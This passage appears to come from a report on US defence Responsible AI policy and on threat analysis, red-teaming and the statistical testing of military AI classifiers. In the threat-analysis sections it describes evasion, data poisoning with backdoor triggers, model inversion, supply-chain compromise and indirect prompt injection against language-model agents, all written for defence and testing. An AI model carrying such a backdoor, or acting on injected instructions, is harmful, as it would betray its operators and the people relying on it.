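5. Ecosystem: cooperate with allies, companies and universities.
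6. Workforce: recruit and train people who understand Responsible AI.

The second and fourth tenets matter most for testing. The second gives some idea of what testing across the life cycle involves. The fourth could be used to make that testing compulsory, because contractors build a system to meet its requirements and testers measure it against them. However, the fourth tenet covers only "applicable" requirements and "appropriate" capabilities, and the memorandum does not define either word.

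The memorandum's deadlines applied to offices, not individual AI projects. Components had 14 days to name their representatives on a Responsible AI Working Council, which included DOT&E and the Inspector General. The council had 150 days, until late October 2021, to finish an implementation plan. DoD published the plan in June 2022, about eight months late.

#### The Defense Innovation Unit's worksheets

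The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) awards prototype contracts to commercial technology companies. It started work on applying the principles in March 2020, a year before the memorandum, and published its guidelines in November 2021. Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute helped write them. Jared Dunnmon, a technical director at DIU, told Federal News Network that the guidelines were aimed at DIU's own projects, but the unit hoped others would use them too.

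The guidelines have a flow chart and a worksheet for each of three stages. At the planning stage, the company and its DoD partners define the task, choose metrics, establish a baseline, and consider who might be harmed. They revisit similar questions while the company develops the system and when DoD deploys it. DIU's staff review the answers and can ask for more.

There was some confusion about whether companies had to use the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) guidelines. *The Department of Defense is issuing AI ethics guidelines for tech contractors* (Heaven, 2021) reported that DIU would require them to do so. A year later, DIU's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence 2022 in Review* described the guidelines as recommendations that a contract could make binding. Some companies had consulted their lawyers to find out whether the guidelines were mandatory.

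Eleven companies tried the guidelines in 2022. DIU estimated that each worksheet took two to six hours to complete, depending heavily on the project's risks. Some companies' first answers were too short for DIU to assess. One company was reluctant to explain how it checked for bias for fear of revealing commercial secrets, so DIU asked it to describe its metrics rather than hand over its source code. DIU noticed that companies with a good grasp of Responsible AI tended to perform better overall. That evidence is encouraging but weak, since there were only eleven companies and DIU gave no figures.

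A completed worksheet is a record of discussion rather than a test result, so it does not show that a system is reliable. DIU considered the process successful if a company had identified and documented its problems, even if it had not solved them. This approach makes sense because companies are more likely to admit a weakness if they will not suffer for it.

The process was weakest after deployment. DoD often lacked the staff or tools to monitor a company's model, and its customers rarely set aside money to do so, so DoD depended on companies to monitor their own models. Most companies that reached this stage were also slow to explain how they maintained their models. As far as DIU knew, nobody in the defence establishment had audited an AI system in use, although DoD had promised testing across the entire life cycle almost three years earlier.

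#### The 2022 Pathway

The Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway divided the six tenets into 64 "lines of effort" and assigned each to one or more offices. Together, these tasks were supposed to produce the tools, processes and staff that projects would need at each stage of the life cycle. CDAO officials told GAO that one of the first tasks DoD completed was having components appoint Responsible AI leads.

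The Pathway is more specific than the principles because it names the offices responsible. But an office can complete its task by producing a tool that no project ever uses. If an office falls behind, the AI systems meant to benefit from its work can still go into service.

#### The 2023 Toolkit

The Toolkit is a website that takes a project team through a long series of questions covering the project from the first idea to use in the field. It builds on DIU's worksheets and, according to the Department of Defense's *DAGR SHIELD and the DoD RAI Toolkit*, lists more than 70 software tools and other aids. The team writes short "Statements of Concern" about risks or opportunities, decides how to measure each one, and tracks them for the rest of the project. The team can save its answers in a file to show reviewers.

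The guide to the website, the Department of Defense's *Responsible AI Toolkit*, gives an example for "governable". A team building an object detector could add software that estimates the detector's uncertainty or recognises images unlike those in its training data. The detector could then flag cases where it is likely to be wrong. This would address the part of the principle about detecting unintended consequences, but it would not provide a way to turn the detector off.

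Some questions are labelled "gate", meaning that the team should resolve them before moving to the next stage. Often the team itself defines the gate, including any threshold for passing. The CDAO planned to supply benchmarks for common types of model in a later version. The process is voluntary and has no legal or policy authority of its own, a significant limitation given that the Department of Defense's *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle* calls the Toolkit the "cornerstone" of the Pathway.

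A team may still have good reasons to use it, because the saved answers could help the team get permission to connect its system to DoD networks or prepare for the review of autonomous weapons under Directive 3000.09.

### An example: testing a bridge classifier

Suppose the Army wants a model that labels bridges in aerial photographs as intact or damaged, so that staff can plan supply routes. If the model labels a damaged bridge as intact, a convoy could drive to a bridge it cannot cross. The opposite error sends the convoy on an unnecessary detour. The table shows the steps from the principle "reliable" to a test of this model.

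| Step | What it means for the classifier | Does it bind the project? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Principle | It must have a defined use, and be subject to testing within that use throughout its life | Yes, but with no pass mark |
| 2. Tenet | Its requirements should include Responsible AI, and its testing should include monitoring in service | It directs offices, which must then direct the project |
| 3. Worksheet or Toolkit question | What counts as success or failure? Which kind of error is worse? Do the photographs match the places where the Army will use it? | Usually not. The obligation can disappear here |
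| 4. Written requirement | It must stay below a stated error rate in a stated test | Yes, if it is in the contract or the programme's approved requirements |
| 5. Test | Testers compare the results with the requirement | Yes, if step 4 produced one |

At the third step, the planning questions in the Department of Defense's *RAI Toolkit* ask the team to translate what users need into what the system must do, and then into performance specifications. Later questions from the Department of Defense ask whether each requirement has a benchmark of success and failure. The team's answers might be:

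- Operational requirement: within an hour of a flight, planners must know which bridges on a route are damaged.
- Functional requirement: the model labels every bridge in daylight photographs taken from between 1,000 and 3,000 metres.
- Performance specification: in a test on 400 photographs of damaged bridges, all from regions absent from the training data, the model labels no more than 12 as intact. In a test on 400 photographs of intact bridges, it labels no more than 40 as damaged.

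The second limit is necessary because a model that labelled every bridge as damaged would pass the first test. The limit of 12 missed bridges allows for luck. Suppose the Army can accept a model that misses up to 5% of damaged bridges, or 20 in 400. If the pass mark were 20, a model that missed slightly more than 5% would still pass almost half the time. With a pass mark of 12, a model that misses 5% has less than a one in 20 chance of passing, while a model that misses 2% passes about 94% of the time.

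The team could cover the rest of the life cycle by requiring a new test with recent photographs after each update and every three months in service. If the model failed, the unit would return to an earlier version or stop using the model. This would also satisfy part of the "governable" principle.

But the team might never open the Toolkit, or it might write "the contractor will monitor accuracy" and leave this out of the contract. The principle would still apply, but the contractor would not have to test the model for the Army, and the model would have no required figure to meet. DoD's 2024 testing manual would not supply one either. DIU recommended including Responsible AI work in the contract's statement of work from the start, so that the company can plan it and charge for it.

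### Are the principles too vague to enforce?

A common objection is that the principles are too general to act on. *A Common Language for Responsible AI*, from CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, says that the principles changed DoD's thinking but are "not sufficient" to guide work from development to operations. It says that standard definitions are one of the first things DoD needs.

The principle calls for "appropriate levels of judgment" without saying what level is appropriate. Suppose an officer looks at a screen for two seconds and approves a strike that an AI system has recommended. The officer has exercised some judgment, and an investigator who thought it was too little could not point to a standard in the principle that the officer had failed to meet.

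DoD had used similar words since 2012 in Directive 3000.09, and American diplomats defended them at international talks in 2016, arguing that no single standard could fit every weapon. They said the right level of judgment depended on factors such as what the weapon did, how its operator controlled it, how close civilians were and how conditions might change. The Board applied the same argument to AI in general, where systems vary even more.

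The same text has to cover both payroll software and weapons. A clerk might only need to check unusual payments once a month, while the operator of a weapon used near civilians might need to examine every target. If the text required a person to approve every output, the payroll software would be useless, but allowing monthly checks would be reckless for the weapon.

This is a good argument for keeping the principles general, but not for keeping the documents beneath them general too. DoD could write one set of minimum requirements for payroll software and another for weapons. The Board recommended something like this when it asked the JAIC to classify uses of AI by risk and scrutinize the dangerous ones more closely. At the end of 2022, DIU reported that there was still no systematic way to sort projects by how much review they needed. The Toolkit then left many thresholds for each project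 to set.

Vague rules can be enforceable if someone has the authority to interpret them. Courts regularly decide whether a driver took "reasonable care", and other drivers can learn from those decisions what the phrase means. No comparable tribunal interprets DoD's principles. Vagueness is also a bigger problem for some principles than for others. An engineer can turn "reliable" into an error rate and can time how long a system takes to obey a command to stop. It is harder to measure whether an officer's judgment was appropriate, although DoD could at least specify what information the officer must see and how much time the officer must have to consider it.

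### Which documents remain in use

The five principles are still DoD policy, and in October 2026 GAO treated both the principles and the Pathway as current. However, DoD's January 2026 strategy changed what the department means by Responsible AI. Eisner (2026) reported in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* that projects do not always follow the guidance closely.

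The Toolkit's status is less certain. It was still online and voluntary in September 2025. Since then, DoD has renamed the CDAO the Super Intelligence Office, following a September 2026 executive order directing agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the office also redesigned its website and removed the names of all but its two most senior officials. The office's head, Cameron Stanley, said that its existing programmes would continue, and the new name does not cancel any policy. But the old website explained the principles and the Toolkit, and project teams with questions about either may now find it harder to work out whom to ask.

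## Considering threats from the start of a project

DoD's principles make the security of every AI system subject to testing, but testers can only try attacks that somebody has thought of. To identify possible attacks, a team does a threat analysis, asking who might want the system to fail, how they could make it fail, and what the consequences would be. Defence and intelligence agencies want teams to begin this analysis at the planning stage, before they collect data or sign contracts.

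### Why the analysis comes first

An opponent who learns that an army is using a vehicle detector can repaint vehicles or set out decoys, and will keep using whatever works. Ordinary hazards such as fog do not adapt to the system in this way. A test in typical conditions therefore provides little evidence of how the detector will perform when an opponent changes those conditions to defeat it.

Early choices are also expensive to reverse. Suppose the Army buys 500 drones with ordinary cameras and then discovers that thermal cameras would have exposed an opponent's decoys. It must refit the drones, collect thermal images, retrain the model and repeat the tests. Corrupted training data causes a similar problem, because deleting the bad images does not remove what the model learned from them. Engineers usually have to retrain the model.

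ODNI made a version of this argument in 2019, when *The AIM Initiative* called for work on adversarial AI alongside work on AI systems. Rob Joyce, then cybersecurity director at the National Security Agency (NSA), later compared AI with the early internet. According to NSA, he wished engineers could go back and build security into the internet from the start, and saw a chance to do so with AI.

DoD (2025), a guide to managing AI cybersecurity risk, gives the most detailed advice for defence projects. It recommends involving cybersecurity staff "as early as possible" and starting a data security plan before buying anything. A plan made that early is partly guesswork, because neither the final design nor the opponent's response is known. DoD accepts that the plan will change but still recommends making one.

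### The mission, the adversaries and their access

Imagine a system that watches drone video and warns a convoy about enemy vehicles ahead. The team first writes down what the system is for and what each kind of failure would cost:

- If it misses a vehicle, the convoy could drive into an ambush.
- If it raises a false alarm, the convoy takes a detour and arrives late.
- If it stops working, the convoy has to send scouts.
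- If its data leak, the opponent learns which vehicles the Army can recognise.

The team then lists possible adversaries and what each can access. An enemy driver can change what the camera sees but cannot access the software. A hacker on the network might alter the video feed. A dishonest employee of a supplier might access the training data, and soldiers who capture a drone might recover the model.

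An attacker's access to a model determines what they can learn about it. In a "white-box" attack, the attacker knows the model's inner workings, while in a "black-box" attack they can only send inputs and observe the answers. It is safer to assume that attackers will learn how a model works, since a drone that flies over enemy territory may eventually crash there.

### Kinds of attack

The next step is to list the attacks that these adversaries could attempt. The standard reference is a taxonomy from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency. In the March 2025 edition, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, classify attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of its life cycle, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. For the convoy system, the main types are:

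- Deceptive inputs, or "evasion". The opponent changes a vehicle's appearance so that a working model mislabels it.
- Corrupted training data, or "poisoning". Someone adds or relabels examples before training. One form creates a "backdoor": the model behaves normally until it meets a particular trigger.
- Stolen models and data. An attacker copies the model, or questions it to work out what was in its training data.
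- Compromised suppliers. The damage arrives inside a dataset, model, software package or piece of hardware that the agency bought.

Theft of training data is easy to overlook because the system keeps working. *An Automated, Scalable Machine Learning Model Inversion Assessment Pipeline* (2025) warns that leaked training data could give an adversary insight into military capabilities and plans. It proposes an automated developmental test so that, before fielding a model, engineers can estimate how much it would reveal.

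Joint guidance that NSA posted with its partners names six components through which suppliers can introduce weaknesses: training data, models, software, infrastructure, hardware and third-party services (TechInformed summarises the list). *Managing Supply Chain Risk to Machine Learning*, from the US National Counterintelligence and Security Center, describes existing frameworks as adequate for managing these risks but says that agencies must apply them differently to machine learning.

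How likely such attacks are in war is uncertain. Vassilev and colleagues write that attackers and researchers have demonstrated them under real-world conditions, and cite stop signs that a model misread as speed limit signs. But the *SABER* page of DARPA, DoD's advanced research agency, describes adversarial attacks as not yet "practically demonstrated in operational settings". Both statements can be true, because a researcher beside a quiet road can control the distance and the light, while an enemy crew has to fool a moving camera through dust. Battlefield conditions make an attack harder, but they are weak evidence of safety, because few people have tried to measure the risk there.

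### Turning a threat into a requirement

The team can now decide what performance to demand. Suppose the convoy system's classifier detects 95% of enemy vehicles in ordinary conditions but only 60% when the enemy uses deception. If half the vehicles in a test involve deception, the average is:

(0.5 × 95%) + (0.5 × 60%) = 77.5%

If the requirement were an average of 75%, the classifier would pass. But that average depends on the test designer's assumption that the enemy deceives the classifier half the time. An enemy who can deceive it every time would reduce its performance to 60%, so it would miss 40 out of 100 vehicles instead of the 22 or 23 suggested by the average.

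Comparing averages can also lead to choosing the wrong system. A second classifier might detect 85% of vehicles in ordinary conditions and 68% under deception. Its average of 76.5% is slightly worse than the first classifier's, but it detects eight more vehicles in every hundred against an enemy who always uses deception. It is the better choice whenever deception affects more than about 56% of vehicles.

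The requirement should therefore set a minimum for performance under deception, separate from the one for ordinary conditions. If the Army can tolerate missing one vehicle in four, the minimum under deception is 75%. Both classifiers fail to meet it, so the team has to change the design or find another way to protect the convoy. Averages are still useful for hazards that nobody controls. If fog covers the road on half of all days, an average over foggy and clear days is a fair forecast.

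Deception takes money and effort, so an enemy will not use it everywhere. An enemy with only a few good decoys or camouflage kits will probably save them for its most important vehicles. The low figure would then apply to the vehicles that the convoy most needs to find.

The team also has to specify whether the 60% is an average across methods of deception or the detection rate against the most effective one. If the classifier's detection rates against three methods were 75%, 60% and 45%, the average would be 60%, but the enemy would choose the method that reduces detection to 45%. The requirement cannot cover every trick, since no camera can identify a truck inside a closed garage. The team therefore has to state which methods, knowledge and resources it assumes the enemy has, based on its list of adversaries. As with the bridge classifier, the requirement also needs a limit on false alarms.

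Even then, the 60% result applies only to the deceptions that testers tried. A cleverer opponent might lower it, which is the main reason to hire people to think like an opponent.

### Red-teaming

In red-teaming, an authorised team acts as an adversary to find weaknesses before a real adversary does. The project should plan this early because the team needs money, time, a safe place to test and, for a commercial product, the supplier's permission. The plan should also specify how much the red team will know about the system and who must fix the weaknesses it finds.

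AI red-teaming often focuses only on the model. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) argue in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* that this neglects weaknesses that arise when models, users and their surroundings interact. They recommend red-teaming the whole system throughout its life cycle as well as testing the model. For the convoy, a red team might delay the classifier's warnings until the trucks have passed the last turning, without tampering with the classifier itself.

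DoD has little experience of doing this with AI in the field. In March 2025 Nathaniel Bastian, an Army officer and DARPA programme manager, presented potential contractors with a plan to change that. In *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, Bastian (2025) said that no DoD organisation had proper guidelines for certifying AI red teams, and that DoD had no testing ground for combining physical, cyber and digital attacks. DoD's sequence of cybersecurity tests already ended with a full adversarial assessment, but its equivalent for AI stopped at finding isolated weaknesses.

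SABER is meant to build a model red team and a set of tools that others can reuse. The two-year programme has two nine-month exercises, the first with a self-driving ground vehicle and the second with a drone. In each, the system's owners try to make it perform well while the red team tries to degrade it, with experiments after one, three, six and nine months. DARPA chose systems that sense and move differently, hoping the methods would also work on other equipment. According to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions* (2025), the red team will receive different amounts of information about the systems, to show how much an attacker's access matters.

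DARPA scores the red team with this formula:

R = 1 / (θ_P × P + θ_T × T + θ_C × C)

P is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance. T and C are the time and cost of preparing the attack, each on a normalised scale. The θ terms are weights that sum to one. Suppose the vehicle normally averages 20 km/h and the red team slows it to 12 km/h, so P is 0.6. If T is 0.5, C is 0.4 and the weights are equal, the denominator is 0.5 and R is 2. The first experiment sets a baseline, and the goal for the fourth is a score 40% higher, or 2.8 in this example.

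This is a reasonable way to measure whether a red team is improving, but it does not set a passing standard for the vehicle. The red team could reach its goal by making the same attack cheaper, without slowing the vehicle any further. Someone else would still have to decide whether 12 km/h is good enough.

DARPA has awarded contracts for SABER, including one worth $4 million to Kitware, a software company that leads the work on physical attacks. DOT&E and NSA are among the programme's partners, according to SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*. DARPA does not appear to have published any results, and the programme is scheduled to run for two years, so it could not finish before 2027. SABER supports the claim that DoD lacked this capability in 2025, but it does not yet show how vulnerable DoD's systems are.

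### Fallbacks, human checks and later changes

The team also has to plan for attacks that succeed. The convoy might slow down and send scouts whenever the classifier's results don't match the radar. Engineers can keep an earlier version of the model ready in case they have to withdraw the current one.

A human check helps only if the person can see the error. Suppose the enemy disguises 100 vehicles and the classifier finds 60. An analyst who looks only at the video the classifier flags will never see the other 40. If the analyst also watches unflagged video of likely ambush sites and spots half of the missed vehicles, the total rises to 80. The team needs to know this at the planning stage because it determines how many analysts the unit must have.

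Teams then have to repeat the analysis whenever something important changes, such as the model, a supplier, the mission or the opponent's tactics. DoD advises teams to define the conditions for retraining before a model enters service. It also warns that monitoring can become a target. An adversary can flood a system with junk data or pointless queries to make monitoring more expensive. At retirement, staff must dispose of the model's weights, test results and data, since an opponent could learn from any of them.

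### Which guidance is mandatory

Most of this guidance is voluntary. Vassilev and colleagues state that their taxonomy has no legal force, and they do not recommend how much risk to accept. DARPA's programme creates no duties for other projects. DoD's *Defense AI Guide on Risk*, which helps teams estimate and compare risks, is also voluntary.

NSA's AI Security Center, set up in 2023, publishes its advice as information sheets. MeriTalk reported that the first, in 2024, was for defence companies and owners of national security systems that deploy AI built by others. In May 2025 the centre released guidance on protecting the data used in AI systems, which NSA (2025) described as a vital part of the supply chain. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) told organisations to choose measures from the joint guidance on supply chains according to their own risk assessments.

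DoD's 2025 guide is also advisory, but it explains a mandatory rule. Under DoD Instruction 8510.01, every DoD system must have a valid authorisation before it operates. A senior "authorising official" in the component reviews the security evidence and can refuse authorisation. An AI model does not need a separate authorisation, but its cybersecurity assessment must be part of the evidence for the system that hosts it.

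This rule includes a named duty and someone able to stop fielding, which are two of the four parts of an enforceable testing requirement. It is weaker on the other two. DoD acknowledges that there is no single answer to how much cybersecurity evidence a model needs, and each organisation sets its own risk tolerance. The authorising official also works for the component that wants the system, although a security assessor reviews the evidence first.

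If engineers cannot fix a serious weakness before deployment, the authorising official can make an exception by accepting the weakness and recording the reasons in a plan for correcting it. In some cases the official can even accept a system that nobody monitors, with a written justification.

A larger gap concerns deception. DoD lists evasion among the threats to systems in use, but the general protections it suggests include access controls, encryption and scanning. These can keep a hacker out of the convoy's network, but they don't stop an enemy from disguising a truck with paint. Authorising officials are "not responsible for model performance", although they should consider performance figures. They could therefore authorise the convoy system even if it detected only 60% of disguised vehicles, unless the system's own requirements set a higher minimum.

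The process behind these authorisations may change. In September 2025 the Department of War (2025) announced a new five-phase approach to cybersecurity risk, with continuous monitoring. The AI guide was still in the Department of War's online library in July 2026.

### Commercial models that DoD did not train

Threat analysis is harder when DoD buys a general-purpose model, such as a large language model, from a company that trained it for millions of customers. DoD did not choose the data or watch the training, and the vendor may refuse to describe either in detail. The team can still do much of the analysis at the outset:

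| Question | What DoD can do at the outset | What needs testing |
|---|---|---|
| What would a failure cost? | Work this out in full, since it depends on the mission | Whether people notice failures in time |
| Who could attack it? | List who can reach its inputs, and assume they can practise on the same model | How often their attacks succeed |
| What did the vendor train it on? | Ask for records and write disclosure into the contract | How it performs on data the vendor has never seen |
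| Did someone plant a backdoor? | Review the vendor's security and suppliers | Whether it behaves strangely, though a clean result proves little |
| What if the vendor changes it? | Require notice and the right to keep the old version | Whether the new version still meets the requirements |

DoD wants the evidence for a model to include its source and "training background". If a vendor will not supply that history, the authorising official has to refuse the system or accept it without that information. Testers also cannot tell whether a public test question was in the training data, so a high score might reflect memorised answers. They need to test the model on new or classified material that the vendor could not have used in training.

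Language models are also vulnerable to a different kind of attack, which Vassilev and colleagues call indirect prompt injection. An attacker hides instructions in material that the model will read, such as a web page. A model that summarises foreign news for analysts regularly reads text that an opponent can write. The danger is greater if the model is an "agent" that can take actions, such as sending messages or changing files. In April 2026 NSA joined allied agencies in publishing guidance on agents. Security on Screen's *NSA joins the ASD's ACSC and others to release guidance* reports that the guidance covers the weaknesses agents inherit from language models and the additional ways they can be attacked.

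DoD's current programmes offer limited help with generative AI models. SABER tests systems that classify what their sensors detect, and Bastian told SIGNAL Media that industry was already red-teaming generative AI. DoD's 2024 testing manual does not apply to generative AI. A project team that buys a language model therefore has to design much of its own testing or rely on the vendor's.

Testing cannot fully replace knowledge of how a model was made. Suppose a backdoor's trigger appears by chance in one in a million ordinary inputs. A test with 10,000 random inputs has only about a 1% chance of including it, while an attacker who knows the trigger can use it every time. The team's best protection is to limit the harm a compromised model could do. For example, the team can let the model draft a message but require a person to send it, and block its access to data the task does not need.

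## Testing before and after deployment

Once a team has listed the ways a system could fail, testers have to find out how often it does. They test in stages because a model that does well on stored images may do badly with a live camera, and a system that works in a laboratory may confuse the soldiers who use it.

### Six stages of testing

The table uses the convoy's vehicle-warning system as its example again.

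| Stage | Input | Measure | Decision it informs | Usual way it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data checks | Training and test images, with records of their origin | Share of wrong labels; coverage of expected terrain, weather and vehicles | Are the data good enough to use? | Near-copies of training images end up in the test set |
| Model test | Held-out images, which the model has never seen | Recall, precision, performance under attack | Is the model worth building into the system? | A good average hides one bad condition |
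| Integrated system test | Live video, the drone's own computer, the radio link | Correct warnings, delay, behaviour when a part breaks | Is the system ready for soldiers to try? | Test conditions are cleaner than real ones |
| Test of people and system together | Ordinary operators doing their normal work | Errors they catch, time they take, workload | Does the unit need a better display, more training or more staff? | Operators concentrate harder because someone is watching |
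| Operational test | A whole unit on realistic missions against a mock enemy | Whether convoys arrive safely | Should DoD field the system? | Too few missions to support the claim |
| Monitoring in use | Logs, and a sample of outputs that someone has checked | Error rate; changes in the incoming video | Should the unit keep the model, retrain it, go back to an old version or stop? | Nobody finds out what the right answers were |

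Data checks are especially important with video. If staff divide the frames of a flight at random between the training and test sets, almost every test frame will have a nearly identical frame in the training set, and the model can score well by memorizing it. Putting all the frames from a flight or region in the same set avoids this. The Department of Defense's 2024 manual on operational testing suggests measuring how much the test data differ from the training data and how closely they match the real environment.

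An integrated test can reveal problems, such as delays, that testing on stored images would not. A convoy moving at 40 km/h covers about 330 metres in 30 seconds, so a correct warning that arrives 30 seconds late may be useless.

The fourth stage is necessary because it is hard to predict how well an analyst and a model will perform together from how well each performs alone. Suppose the model finds 90% of vehicles and an analyst working alone finds 80%. If they miss vehicles independently, together they will find 98%. But if the analyst trusts the model and stops searching, they will find only 90%. Testers can measure the model's effect by giving the same analysts comparable videos with and without it. DoD's manual also calls for evidence on whether users can predict what the system will do and notice when it behaves unexpectedly.

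### How many trials a claim needs

Suppose the Army wants to claim that the system misses fewer than 1% of enemy vehicles. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. Testers want an inadequate system to have at most a 5% chance of passing, so they need:

(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms gives:

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

The inequality changes direction because ln(1 − p) is negative. For p = 1% the answer is 298.1, so the testers need 299 trials without a failure.

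| Claim, with 95% confidence | Trials needed with no failures |
|---|---|
| Failure rate below 10% | 29 |
| Below 5% | 59 |
| Below 1% | 299 |
| Below 0.1% | 2,995 |
| Below 0.01% | 29,956 |

Dividing 3 by a failure rate gives the approximate number of independent trials a system must complete without failure to show, with 95% confidence, that it fails less often than that. For a failure rate of 1%, this is about 300 trials. A system that fails 1% of the time or more will pass this test at most about one time in 20, but this does not mean that a system that passes has a 95% probability of being good enough.

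The test is also hard for good systems to pass. A system with a true failure rate of 0.5%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of completing 299 trials without a failure. As with the bridge classifier, testers can allow for bad luck, but here they need a longer test. Allowing up to two failures in 628 trials supports the same 1% claim and raises this system's chance of passing to about 39%.

These numbers hold only if the trials are independent, and video frames from the same flight are not. Suppose testers use 3,000 frames, 100 from each of 30 flights. A common correction divides the total by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of frames per flight and r is the correlation between results from the same flight. If r is 0.5, the 3,000 frames are equivalent to about 59 independent trials. A perfect score would then support a claim that the failure rate is below about 5%, not the 0.1% the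 testers might have assumed.

A claim about a particular condition needs trials in that condition. To show a failure rate below 1% in each of clear weather, fog, snow and darkness, testers need 1,196 successes in total. They can run that many trials with stored images but not with field exercises. Twenty convoy missions without a failure support only a claim that the failure rate is below about 14%. Testers therefore use images and simulations to look for rare errors, and a smaller number of missions to check that the results hold in the field.

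CNAS recommends that DoD adapt its test safety policies to AI-enabled and autonomous systems, because the crash of an uncrewed vehicle poses a different risk to human life than the crash of a crewed one. This could make field trials cheaper for some systems.

### Why test results expire

A test result applies to one version of a system in one set of conditions, and under concept drift those conditions change. Suppose the convoy's model misses 0.5% of vehicles in clear weather and 8% in snow. If 2% of vehicles appear in snow, it misses 0.65% overall and meets the 1% limit. If that share rises to 40% in winter, the same model misses 3.5%.

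The Army would not need to repeat the whole test in this case. If testers recorded the results for each condition separately, staff can recalculate the average for the new weather. They need new trials if the rate within a condition changes, for example because the enemy starts using a different kind of netting.

Replacing the model invalidates more of the test evidence. Suppose that in a test on 3,000 images, the old model missed 20 vehicles and the new one missed 12, but nine of those 12 were trucks in snow that the old model had found. The new model misses fewer vehicles overall but leaves the convoy worse off in winter. Testers can catch this by running both versions on the same images and examining the cases where their results differ.

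When a team replaces a model, it may need to repeat only some of the tests. Earlier tests of the camera, the radio link and the stop command may remain valid if the new model takes the same inputs, produces outputs in the same form and runs just as fast. Results from tests with operators are less likely to remain valid, because operators learn to expect the old model's mistakes. To find which claims depended on the part that changed, the team can use an assurance case, a written argument that links each claim to the tests supporting it.

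Held-out images also become less reliable as a test each time developers see the results and adjust the model, because the adjustments fit the model a little more closely to those images. The manual's independent test dataset avoids this problem, and the manual suggests letting the dataset grow over time. Frequent updates increase the amount of testing needed, and DoD now aims to deploy new models within 30 days.

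### Monitoring a system in use

To measure errors in service, someone has to find out the right answers. The unit could check 20 randomly chosen video clips a day by hand, including clips in which the model flagged nothing. Suppose it investigates whenever it finds four or more errors in 100 clips, which is five days of checks. If the error rate is still 1%, the unit would investigate unnecessarily about 2% of the time. If the rate has risen to 5%, the unit would detect the change about 74% of the time. Checking more clips would make detection more reliable but take analysts away from other work.

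A cheaper method is to monitor the model's inputs, for example by measuring whether the video has become darker or contains unfamiliar shapes. Software can do this without having the correct answers. But many changes in the video are harmless, and an opponent could fool the model with a small change that doesn't trigger an alert.

DoD's manual requires programme managers to decide in advance what will trigger a new operational test after fielding. Test organisations must make it possible to detect drift promptly and must support safeguards such as automatic alerts or a return to an earlier version. But the manual does not set a maximum time between monitoring checks or an error rate at which a unit must stop using the system.

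### What DoD requires and what it recommends

The manual adds rules for AI to the Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024), which covers operational and live fire testing in general. How binding each provision is depends largely on its verb. "Must" and "will" express duties, "should" a recommendation and "may" an option.

| Subject | Verb | What the provision covers |
|---|---|---|
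| Data plan | Must | Identifying and describing the data for training and testing |
| Realistic data | Should | Making the training, validation and test data representative of operations |
| Independent test data | Must | Withholding data from the developers for the independent test |
| The model alone | May | Testing for security, bias and performance under attack, among other things |
| The model in its system | Must | Testing how it interacts with other components and with people |
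| Live fire testing | Must | Including attacks such as evasion and data poisoning |
| Changes after fielding | Must | Writing a plan to notice changes that may require more testing |

Live fire testing evaluates whether a system can survive an attack and destroy its targets. It once meant shooting at vehicles, and the manual extends it to attacks on AI. Only certain programmes have to do live fire testing, but those that do must include adversarial attacks, which are optional in tests of the model alone.

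The Department of Defense's February 2025 guidebook on developmental testing is advisory. It recommends involving testers while engineers are still developing the model, and checking that each requirement can be tested in practice. It also recommends formal methods, which use mathematical proofs and could show, for example, that a stop command always overrides the model. The guidebook does not cover systems that use only hand-written rules, because ordinary software testing is enough for them.

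The guidebook also summarises the CDAO's test frameworks, which cover testing the model, its integration into a system and its use by people, as well as operational testing. These frameworks are part of the guidance and best practices on testing AI that the manual makes the CDAO responsible for issuing. The CDAO has also funded free software for testing image-recognition models through the Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability programme.

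The Department of Defense (2025) published a companion guidebook for autonomous systems in September. CSIAC's 2025 slides list a new instruction on developmental testing as a future document, so binding rules specific to AI were further along for operational testing than for developmental testing.

A newer instruction, in force since 8 September 2026, addresses some of the remaining gaps. *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) reports that DoD components must verify that an AI-enabled capability meets its performance benchmarks before deployment and must monitor those benchmarks continuously in operation. Teams must also record which models and versions they used to generate or test software. The duty to test before and after deployment is clear, but the components themselves judge whether their benchmarks and fixes are sufficient.

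### Technical difficulties, especially with language models

The US National Academies, which advise the government on science, spent more than a year studying these problems for the Air Force. Their report, *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), credits the Air Force with 75 years of rigorous testing, built on trained staff, steady funding and a strong test culture. But the service lacked the processes and infrastructure to test AI with nearly the same rigour, according to Federal News Network's account of the study. It had built its test facilities for physical weapons. The National Academies thought other federal agencies had similar difficulties.

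DoD's guidebook gave a similar warning two years later, listing frequent changes to AI systems among the reasons testers cannot easily generalise from one test.

Language models are even harder to test, and the guidebook, like the 2024 manual, leaves generative AI to future editions. An image either contains a truck or it doesn't, but a summary of an intelligence report can be accurate in every sentence and still omit a crucial fact. Someone has to judge the summary, and judges make mistakes. If they miss half of all failures, 299 apparent successes support a claim that the failure rate is below about 2%, rather than 1%. A model may also answer a question correctly but get it wrong when a user rephrases it, so testers need a sample of how real users write.

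An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time, and cannot recover from an error, will complete a 50-step task only about 61% of the time. To complete 99% of such tasks, it could fail on no more than about one step in 5,000. Testing whole tasks avoids the need to assume that errors at different steps are independent, but it takes a lot of expert time. If an expert needs two hours to check each task, checking 299 trials takes almost 600 hours, and the team may have to start again when the vendor changes the model.

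### Who tests independently

Contractors and programme offices benefit from good test results, so each service has an operational test agency, such as the Army Test and Evaluation Command. These agencies are independent of the programme but still belong to the service that wants the weapon.

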